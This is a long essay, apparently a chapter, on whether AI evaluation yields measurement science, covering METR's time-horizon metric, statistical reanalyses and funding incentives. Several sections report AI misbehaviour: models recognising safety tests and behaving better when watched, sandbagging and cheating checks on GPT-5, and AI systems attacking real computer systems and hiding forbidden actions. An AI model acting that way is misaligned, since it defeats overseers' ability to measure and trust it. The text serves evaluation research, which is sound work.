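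Explanation suffered as well, on this account. In 2017 two researchers accepting a prize compared deep learning to alchemy. Koch and Peterson expect other sciences to face the same choice, and give protein structure as an example. Biologists had long held a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved that task, but Koch and Peterson say this brought nobody closer to understanding how proteins fold. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports a trend consistent with this view. Since 2015, deep learning and AI have grown faster than total research output in all four broad domains of science, while linear and logistic regression, which researchers often use to estimate how one factor affects another, have stagnated or fallen behind. But a change of technique is only a rough sign of a change of aim, since a biologist can use a neural network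 to choose an experiment that explains something.

The dates weaken the argument that shared tests caused the field to narrow. AI researchers competed on such tests for about 25 years before 2013, and for most of that time several approaches flourished, along with the mathematical theory of learning that supplied the VC dimension. The field narrowed when graphics chips, huge datasets and the budgets of technology companies arrived together. Koch and Peterson include all of these in their explanation, but counts of papers can't separate their effects from those of the tests. The tests may have been necessary for the narrowing but not sufficient.

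Defenders of shared tests reply that such tests let unpopular ideas win. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept it. The hidden Markov model had benefited in the same way in 1987. Both cases are persuasive, but both methods won because they already scored well. Shared tests don't help a promising method that needs ten more years of work, and someone has to fund it in the meantime.

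Shared tests let anyone see that error rates had fallen, which was more than Pierce thought the field could show in 1969. But some reported gains were not real. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* cites studies in which the winner depended on the choice of test set, or in which random variation between training runs was much larger than the reported improvement. Gillick and Cox published statistical methods that address part of this problem in 1989, yet leaderboards still rarely show error bars.

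### Edison's quadrant or Pasteur's

Most teams in these competitions belonged in Edison's quadrant. They wanted a lower error rate on the next test and did not have to find out why a method achieved it. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, gave Koch and Peterson a similar description of the later field: "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering."

Some of the people who ran and studied the tests did work closer to Pasteur's. They started from a sponsor's practical problem, how to compare search systems without reading every document, and produced findings that apply to any collection. But they left open the large question of why benchmarks worked when AI researchers put test data online and reused it for years, against statisticians' advice to keep it locked away. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* remarks that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and,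 yet, they did". The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* still treats the reason as unclear.

The case can be read as an example of Edison's quadrant or of Pasteur's. On the Edison reading, DARPA bought better products, and researchers studied measurement only as far as a fair competition required. On the Pasteur reading, the need for trustworthy scores led researchers to general questions, as brewing led Gosset, and with a little more money or patience they would have gone on to study predictive validity. The Pasteur reading gives a stronger reason to fund AI evaluation and expect science to follow.

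NIST's budgets and correspondence would help decide between these readings. If its staff spent a steady share of their time studying the tests as well as running them, that favours the Pasteur reading. If staff or others proposed studies of real users and the sponsors refused to pay, the limit was funding, not the method. If nobody proposed such studies, the competitions probably narrowed the questions people thought to ask.

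Speech recognition adopted shared tests in 1987, search in 1992, and machine vision later in the 1990s. A historian could also use these different dates to compare the Pasteur and Edison readings. If the Pasteur reading is right, papers about the tests themselves should become more common in each field soon after its first competition, and researchers in other fields should use the findings. If the Edison reading is right, such papers should appear mainly when teams dispute a ranking, and stop once the dispute is over.

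The most direct evidence would come from the sponsors. Intelligence agencies helped pay for TREC because they had documents to search. If any of them tried several competing systems on its own files and kept the results, someone could check whether the systems that did best at TREC also did best on those files.

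## What AI testing since 2023 has added to measurement science

Shared tests let researchers rank speech recognisers and search engines reliably, but were much less useful for predicting how those systems would perform outside the tests. Testers of language models faced the same problem once developers began to base safety decisions on their results. Since 2023 these testers have had money, staff and pressing problems, so their record is a small trial of the idea that applied testing produces measurement science.

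### Two accounts of what was missing

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, described the gap in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024). Changing only the format of a prompt could move the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points, and Anthropic had seen shifts of about five points from changes as small as relabelling an answer from (A) to (1). Tests for dangerous abilities pose a further difficulty because they are meant to find the most a model can do. In late 2023 Google's Gemini Ultra overtook GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the help of a new prompting method. Days later Microsoft put GPT-4 narrowly back in front by prompting it better, which showed that its earlier score had not been its limit.

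Apollo Research thought researchers in a mature field could state what a test measures, how much of the possible input range it covers, whether a rerun gives the same answer, and how well results on current models predict results on later ones. Apollo wanted public funders such as NSF and NIST to pay for work on these questions, and large developers to contribute because they would benefit too.

A year later Weidinger and colleagues put more weight on how people use the systems. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. In one of their examples, AI-written code runs correctly but users misunderstand and misapply it. A developer who learned of this after release could add a test of whether people can follow the code. They also warned about cost. Running the HELM benchmarks once on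 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours on specialised chips, even though two developers let the project use their models free.

Statistics can help answer most of Apollo's questions, but answering Weidinger and colleagues' questions requires records of real use. Testers have since made more progress with the statistics.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests models for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists among its aims better predictors of those abilities and a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities. Together, these aims fit Pasteur's quadrant about as well as anything in AI evaluation.

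Its best-known result is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A score of 60% on a set of programming tasks means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. METR therefore hires skilled people to do the same tasks and records how long they take. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR then runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve:

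ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, a 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than its horizon. The log-odds of success are therefore 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the chance of success is e^1.2/(1 + e^1.2), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance falls to 23%. The same model reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

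The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so someone who already knows the project would be faster.

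The first paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the paper's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and forecasters have built on it. Some readers draw broader conclusions than METR did. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes chief executives changing strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although the tasks behind the chart cover only programming and AI research.

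### What other researchers found in the data

METR released its results and analysis code, which others have used to study its method. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) tries a simpler rule, borrowed from radioactive decay. If an agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human time, its chance of success is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the time a human needs for the task and *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The table compares this rule with METR's curve for the model with a two-hour horizon.

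| Time a skilled person needs | METR's curve | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |

The rules nearly agree on short tasks but differ almost fourfold at eight hours, and METR has few tasks that long. The same paper points out that human time can't fully explain how hard a task is for AIs, because they fail some spatial puzzles that people find simple and quickly finish other work that would take people an extremely long time.

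The human times are also uncertain, but METR's original analysis treated them as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, included this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a two-hour horizon could be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. The trend could still be biased if METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

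The most thorough study is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They fitted it on some groups of related tasks and tested it on others. Their estimates were more accurate than those from an improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used.

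They found that task difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes people, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Suppose a model solves 52% of three-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, which puts its horizon between six and seven minutes. If the next version solves five points more of each, its horizon passes 30 minutes. This modest improvement multiplies the horizon about fivefold, but a fivefold increase starting from 30 minutes would take a much larger improvement.

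Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR may therefore have measured ability well but expressed it in units that don't quite fit.

Much of the theory behind METR's curve was old. METR's first paper compares the curve to item response theory, which Rasch and Lord developed for school and army tests. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long humans take, not on the models' answers. The Lexile Framework had already tied reading ability to an outside scale. METR's contribution was to apply the idea to AI agents and pay for the human timings. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have given METR access to models and free usage.

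Nguyen and Fithian turned this into a general procedure, which they call capability anchoring, for any test whose tasks have a meaningful outside measure. They also list what a tester must check, such as whether the outside measure predicts success and whether equal steps on it mean the same thing throughout its range. Human time may not be the right measure for other kinds of tasks. METR found that it predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study using thousands of workers' evaluations found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

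### Why the measurements are getting harder

METR began to run out of long tasks that AI could not solve soon after the chart became famous. In early 2026 its suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and AI had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to a METR researcher's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR later warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

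Adding new tasks helps, but it also changes the results. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. A time horizon therefore describes a model and a set of tasks together, and the only way to make it more general is to decide which wider population of tasks the set should represent.

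In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next attempt. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Human performance is a poor standard of comparison at that point because testers have to find better people or give them more time, and both are expensive.

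The tasks on which people still outperform models are often ones that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives two examples. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. It also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In a year, models moved from "clearly below the bar" on such tasks to "borderline above the bar" with newer releases such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Matt Putz of METR still expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

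When people do the marking, testers also have to measure how well the markers agree. If two judges each call half the designs useful, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, even if they were guessing. Psychologists correct for this with Cohen's kappa. For judges who agree on 70% of the designs, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is only moderate agreement. METR's problem has led it back to a question that psychologists have studied for decades, and a good answer would help anyone who tests legal advice or medical notes.

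### Models that recognise a test

Safety testing has also shown that a model can suspect it is being tested, which ordinary benchmarks were unlikely to reveal. In March 2025 Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote in its reasoning that a safety scenario was probably a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be misleading.

Suppose a model recognises 40% of test prompts as tests and misbehaves on 1% of those, but misbehaves on 6% of the rest. Its measured rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%. In real use, where it has little reason to suspect a test, the rate will be closer to 6%. If the next version misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 90% of the prompts, its measured rate falls to 1.5%, and the developer seems to have made the model safer. This calculation has the same form as the earlier one for a benchmark that mixes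 tasks a model saw in training with tasks it did not.

Counting only the prompts that the model did not recognise as tests may not correct the result, because those prompts may be the mildest rather than the least contrived, and a model may recognise a test without writing so. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a related check before the release of GPT-5, in which an AI reviewed the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also detected many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions meant to show whether anything had made the results misleading, and the answers increased METR's confidence.

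Other testers have taken up the finding, including the researchers who simulated the deployment of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models. The finding came from AI testing, but the general problem is much older. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne gave the name "demand characteristics" to the cues that let volunteers guess an experiment's purpose. Psychologists can disguise an experiment, and realistic simulations are the nearest equivalent for AI.

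### Statistics that testers borrowed

Testers also learned that repeated runs tell them less than they seem to. If each run of a model on a task were independent, Nguyen and Fithian's baseline would predict that all the runs agree for about 60% of the pairs of model and task. They agreed for 83%. In general, *n* runs with a correlation ρ are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. METR normally runs each model six times on each task. If the correlation were 0.8, those six runs would be worth 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent ones, so new tasks would add far more information than extra runs.

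Survey statisticians have adjusted their error estimates for related responses since at least the 1960s, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. In 2024 Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended a similar correction for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. The UK AI Security Institute later released HiBayES, software for fitting multilevel statistical models to test results. NIST's separation of benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy rests on the distinction between variation across questions and variation across runs. These methods work for any benchmark. AI testers mainly contributed the decision to use them and tools that make them easy to use.

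Item response theory has produced newer results, because it allows testers to put models that took different tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability *C* and a benchmark's difficulty, with one number for each. They then looked for a link to METR's horizons and found that

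horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the scale, which corresponds to about 3.8 minutes, close to the four minutes in METR's data. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65, which corresponds to about three hours, compared with two hours and 17 minutes in METR's data. The formula had an R² of 0.85, while individual benchmarks had a median R² of 0.62. A single capability score does not capture some differences between models. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

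The method also partly meets Apollo's appeal to developers, since Google DeepMind paid for the work and the code is public. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR has also used. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's recent study of Anthropic found the company had progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders who use the index can't check it against that evidence.

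In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of individual tasks from models' successes and failures, then used METR's human completion times to convert difficulty to hours. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. A tester can then estimate how long a new task takes people without hiring anyone to do it. Liu and colleagues ran three of their benchmarks with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software.

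They found that the length of task models can solve doubles about every six months, and present this as independent support for METR. The support is only partly independent, because their conversion uses METR's human times. An error in those times would pass into their results, as it would into Ho and colleagues' formula. They also assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian later found the flat stretch. The AIQ researchers who predicted benchmark scores from eight questions avoided dependence on METR's times, but did not try to express ability in units a buyer would understand.

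None of this shows how well a model does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted from Epoch's index with internal figures that OpenAI and Google published. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a converted horizon of eight hours corresponds to about 15 minutes on the company's own work. The companies' work is messier than METR's tasks, and the conversion adds its own errors, so the gap has at least two causes, which nobody has yet separated. Weidinger and colleagues had still asked for this kind of comparison, and it came from a writer using published figures rather than from a testing body.

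### The benchmarks that added little

METR's chart is a success, and researchers tend to study successes, so the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary practice. At least 223 of those benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measured, a problem that better statistics can't fix.

Those 223 may be weak evidence against the claim that applied testing leads to science. Apollo Research observed that academics had produced most of the benchmarks that drove machine learning forward, so many of the 445 probably had no customer waiting for a decision and may belong nearer to Stokes's unnamed quadrant than to Pasteur's or Edison's. A fairer test would compare benchmarks built to inform a particular decision with benchmarks built for a paper. If the builders of the first group defined their concepts more carefully, that would be good evidence that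 practical use imposes discipline.

### A tally for the next few years

Someone could start recording now what AI testing adds to measurement science. The record would list every evaluation project at a few testing bodies, such as METR, NIST and the UK AI Security Institute, and every grant for evaluation theory from a few funders, all entered before anyone knows the results. It would include general findings about tests, but not the scores of particular models. A finding would count once someone who had no part in it used it to predict the behaviour of a model released later, more accurately than the previous method allowed. The record would also include the cost, who raised the question, what older mathematics the researchers used, and who checked or repaired the result.

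If findings from testing bodies passed this check more often for the same money, Stokes's case would be stronger. If they passed only after separately paid people corrected them, as two university statisticians did with METR's curve, a funder would have reason to pay those people directly. The theorems about which metrics a finite sample can support are a good case for the theory side, because they would count only if testers changed how they score models.

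Nguyen and Fithian could start checking now by publishing predictions for METR's newest tasks before seeing which ones the models solved. Reviewers could repeat the 2025 review on benchmarks published from 2026 to 2028 to see whether the share with no agreed definition had fallen. They could do this without knowing which benchmarks had been built to inform a decision.

The full tally would take time to give a clear answer. If testing produced eight successful findings and theory produced four at the same cost, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 39% of the time even if the two were equally productive. With 30 and 15, the figure would be about 4%. One funder is unlikely to see 45 such findings in a few years, so several would have to agree on the same rules and pool their lists.

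## Whether testing crowds out understanding, and how funders respond

A tally like that would compare testers and theorists who are funded separately. But often the same few people run the tests, answer the developer's questions and are supposed to use whatever time remains to find out what the tests measure. The Bowman committee thought in 1945 that practical work would always crowd out the search for understanding in such cases, and economists have since worked out the conditions under which it does.

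### A bonus that removes a task

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples was teachers, who may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

Suppose an evaluator divides the month between running tests, which the employer can count, and finding out why tests mislead, which nobody can count. The evaluator likes the job enough to work 16 days a month without extra reward and doesn't mind how those days are divided. Further days are tiring, and the effort of working *T* days is as bad for the evaluator as losing 25(*T* − 16)² dollars. Spending *t* days on either task is worth $4,000 × √*t* to the employer, so each extra day on a task adds less than the one before.

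On a fixed salary, the evaluator will spend eight days on each task if the employer asks, and the work is worth 4,000(√8 + √8), or about $22,600. Now the employer adds a bonus of $100 for each day's worth of completed tests. The evaluator works until the effort of another day would outweigh the $100, which happens at 18 days, and spends all 18 on tests because research earns no bonus. The evaluator works longer and runs more than twice as many tests, but the work is now worth 4,000√18, or about $17,000, a quarter less than before. A bonus of $1 would be slightly worse, since the evaluator would still spend every day on tests but would work almost no extra time.

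The employer could also pay for understanding, if someone could judge it. At $100 a day for both tasks, the evaluator would work nine days on each, which is worth about $1,270 more than the fixed-salary arrangement after accounting for the extra effort. But suppose a review panel's monthly judgement of the research is typically wrong by the equivalent of 20 days' work. The bonus then swings by about $2,000 for reasons the evaluator can't control, and a cautious person might want another $2,000 a month to accept that risk, which would make the fixed salary better. In the model, this compensation grows with the square of the swing, so if the panel were typically wrong by only ten days, it would fall to $500 and paying for both tasks would be worthwhile.

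This suggests a mechanism for the committee's claim and also limits the claim. Testing drives out understanding when the employer rewards what it can count, and how far the employer can correct this depends on how well anyone can judge the work that can't be counted.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the tasks between people. In an example with invented figures, two evaluators on fixed salaries who split their time evenly would produce work worth $32,000. If one only ran tests and received the bonus, while the other only did research and did not, they would produce about $870 more after accounting for the extra effort. That gain disappears if the researcher's work loses more than about 5% of its value because the researcher no longer sees the tests firsthand. A manager could therefore approach the dispute between separate theory and use-inspired research by trying to estimate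 how much value a researcher's work loses when the researcher leaves the testing team.

The model is incomplete. The reward for testing is usually a renewed contract or an on-time launch, not a cash bonus. Many evaluators also prefer research. One who would give up $150 to spend a day on research will ignore a $100 bonus for testing, and the employer may then have trouble getting the tests done. Still, Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy, restricting the work that competes with a task the employer can't reward, is easy to use. A manager can bar launch work on two days a week without having to measure understanding.

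### Tests that have to convince somebody

Even a team with protected time has to decide what a test is for. One critic of AI safety evaluations argues that researchers should design a test either to generate insight or to persuade people, because a test designed for both will probably do neither.

The two aims call for different designs. A test meant to persuade a regulator should be simple, so that an outsider can see the designers could not have arranged the result. If the designers make five arbitrary choices with two options each, such as the wording of the prompt and whether the model gets a second attempt, there are 32 possible versions of the test. If each version had an independent 5% chance of producing an alarming result by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. Results from similar versions tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but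 the regulator doesn't know how many versions the designers tried.

An evaluator who wants to know why the model misbehaves needs those variations, and may have to run all 32. Running four or five as a compromise would look arbitrary to the regulator and give the evaluator little evidence about the cause.

METR's time horizon is a partial counterexample. The headline number persuaded executives, and statisticians learned a good deal from the data behind the chart. So the same data can serve both aims, as long as someone sets the headline test in advance and releases the rest for others to study.

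The critic still favours funding talented people to work on evaluations, and wants to change how they do the research, not which grants funders make. I doubt the two can be separated so easily, since the terms of a grant largely determine whether anyone has time for the other 31 versions.

### When a number replaces the question

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which measures progress in interpretability on proxy tasks, faces a similar objection. A critic of that approach describes two ways to judge the work, by what researchers learned about a model and by whether their method improved a chosen metric. The critic expects the second to take over because a better score is easier to see than a gain in understanding. Interpretability also requires more than competing methods do, since it needs access to a model's internals and they need only the text the model writes.

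Suppose one team spends six months on a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it catches 80 of 100 planted faults. Another team spends a week prompting a second model to read transcripts, and it catches 82. If the two methods caught 68 of the same faults, the detector found 12 that the transcript reader missed, perhaps because the model never wrote anything about them. Those 12 could be the most important finding of the year, but a manager who looks only at the totals would conclude that the six months were wasted and cancel the detector work.

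The critic's main example comes from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The first copy could therefore guess something from context that the snapshot doesn't contain, such as that the model suspected a test. The critic concludes that the method fails on understanding, since nobody can trace a phrase in the description back to particular numbers, and might in time fail on safety too.

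Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some good evidence on the other side. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these cases by independent methods.

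That last finding is useful for both understanding and practice. Anyone correcting a safety score for test recognition needs to know how often a model recognises a test without saying so. The independent checks did more to establish the finding than the benchmark result, which would not have been enough alone because a tool can beat its rivals on average and still produce a false description in a particular case. A team focused on improving a metric has little reason to do such checks.

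### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the direction that worries the critic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that over the past year the team had shifted its focus to research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. Before that, it had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts.

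This is partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a tester who reads only the written reasoning will miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The team already bases production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

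We would expect something like this from Holmström and Milgrom's model, since incidents are visible and investigating them has an obvious customer, whereas a complete account of a neural network has no deadline or buyer. Eighteen months is also much shorter than the nine years Hindsight found between directed basic research and its use in a weapon, though AI research moves faster than missile design did.

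But Lindsey also gives a scientific reason: a complete account proved difficult, while translation into text proved tractable. A team that drops an approach because it isn't working has not necessarily given in to pressure. The team is also keeping its basic research on how models think and generalise. New forms of reasoning that a monitor can't read are the sort of phenomenon that Langmuir found in General Electric's components.

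The investigations will give some indication of which reading is right. Suppose the team looks into 12 incidents next year. If it writes 12 reports that each end in a fix, it has done valuable work in Edison's quadrant. If it finds that eight of the incidents began with the same feature of training, and uses this to predict which new models will misbehave, it has done work in Pasteur's quadrant. Outsiders could count both kinds of result from published reports, if Anthropic publishes the failures too.

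Other researchers are pursuing full understanding just as Anthropic moves away from it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes these mixed responses to ordinary flaws in the design of the early networks and weak tools for studying them. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, which had once seemed incoherent, are easy to interpret.

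Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, a complete account is closer than the teams that changed course believed, and a funder who followed them would have stopped funding work on it at a bad time. Isenson's advice to keep several sources of funding in every field applies here, since nobody yet knows which approach is better.

### What funders pay for

Anthropic can change its team's priorities in a year because it pays the salaries, but outside funders have to write their priorities into the terms of a grant. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* justifies philanthropic funding with Nelson's argument that companies have little incentive to fund research whose benefits are spread widely or arrive late. It calls basic safety science a global public good.

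Arena, which ranks AI models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers, also funds academic work on evaluation. Other large sources include the UK AI Security Institute, NIST, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The last column of the table is a judgement based on each programme's terms, not its results.

| Programme | Money and time | What it is for | Likely quadrant |
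|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026) | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more, for 1–3 years | General findings about AI risks, including how to evaluate them | Pasteur |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project (2025) | £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment research, from complexity theory to benchmark design | Pasteur, with some Bohr |
| Coefficient Giving, capability evaluations (2025) | $200,000 to $5 million for 6 months to 2 years | Harder tests of dangerous abilities, research on evaluation, better access for outside testers | Edison and Pasteur |
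| NIST, joint centre at Carnegie Mellon (2024) | $6 million for the centre | Methods and tools for testing AI systems | Edison, or Pasteur if the findings generalise |
| AI Forge, with NIST's AI centre (2026) | Up to $1.5 million for 12 months | Demonstrated progress on a listed challenge | Edison or Pasteur, depending on the challenge |
| Arena, academic grants | Up to $50,000 | Ranking methods, measurement and validity, human preferences, safety | Pasteur, on a small scale |

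The British programme comes closest to a separate budget for theory. The institute tests models itself, but its Alignment Project invited specialists in subjects such as learning theory and game theory, who need not run any tests. They still had to connect their work to AI alignment, so work on a theorem about finite samples with no intended use would probably need funding from elsewhere.

The size of a grant affects the kind of understanding researchers can pursue. Arena's $50,000 probably covers less than a year of a doctoral student's time at an American university, once tuition is included. That is enough to reanalyse existing data or prove a theorem, and Arena collects the kind of votes that a reanalysis would need. But Arena is paying for research on methods that its own rankings depend on, so a researcher who found a serious flaw in those rankings would be criticising the sponsor.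 Arena could reduce this problem by promising in advance that fellows may publish whatever they find.

Studies of predictive validity cost far more. To find out whether a test predicts errors on hospital wards, a researcher has to follow several models on real wards and see whether those with better scores make fewer errors. With three models, the correlation between scores and errors would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten models the threshold is about 0.63, and with 30 about 0.36. If following one model for two months costs $60,000, following ten would cost $600,000, which is most of a grant in Schmidt Sciences' lower tier, and following 30 would cost $1.8 million. Evaluators who can't raise that much will tend to study construct validity, which they can do with existing scores.

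### Asking for an argument about validity

Schmidt Sciences also warned applicants, in a call for proposals that closed in May 2026, that it would regard benchmarks or evaluations "without a credible validity argument" as uncompetitive. The argument could address construct validity, predictive validity, or whether the test remains informative once developers try to score well on it.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose scores on a new test of discharge summaries predict errors on the ward. Developers then train their models on similar tasks, and scores rise by 15 points, but errors on the ward do not fall. The original study was correct, but the test no longer predicts errors. An applicant could plan for this by keeping a private version of the test and checking each year whether scores on the two versions have diverged.

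Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the research agenda behind the call, goes further. It includes the questions of what evidence would justify relying on a test in a safety case and what would show that the claim of reliability was wrong. It also prioritizes estimating rare failures that may never appear in a finite test, the problem in Srivastava's theorem, and developing tests that remain useful when a model knows it is being tested. These questions are good examples of Pasteur's quadrant because they are general and have a practical use.

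The call may protect understanding most effectively by requiring applicants to state what would happen if the project succeeded and what Schmidt Sciences would learn if it failed. Applicants who only plan to build a larger benchmark will struggle with the second part, because little can be learned from a failed benchmark. It is easier to answer for a project that checks whether an existing benchmark predicts errors on hospital wards, since a negative result would give hospitals a reason to stop relying on that benchmark.

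In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, these rules help the panel judge the task that nobody could measure. Their weakness, shared by any rule about proposals, is that applicants write the argument before they do the work. A funder could hold back a fifth of the money until the applicant reported a prediction and its outcome. But that would make accurate prediction the measured task, and applicants would learn to predict near-certain outcomes. Reviewers would have to judge how surprising the prediction was, as DARPA's testers have to judge how narrow a guarantee is.

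Judging by the titles of the projects Schmidt Sciences has already funded, the approach seems to attract the right kind of work. One project concerns how generalisation can be mistaken for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training. Another looks for Hawthorne effects in reasoning models, after the idea that workers behave differently when watched. The list also includes benchmarks for AI agents and cybersecurity, which could be research on measurement or simply more tests.

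### The White House gives up the linear model

The largest American funder has meanwhile changed its account of how science works. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to the president by the science adviser Michael Kratsios, appeared in July as a successor to Bush's report. It says the linear model was a simplification even in 1945 and has been "increasingly inadequate" since. Like Stokes, it describes discovery as usually an iterative loop between fundamental and applied work.

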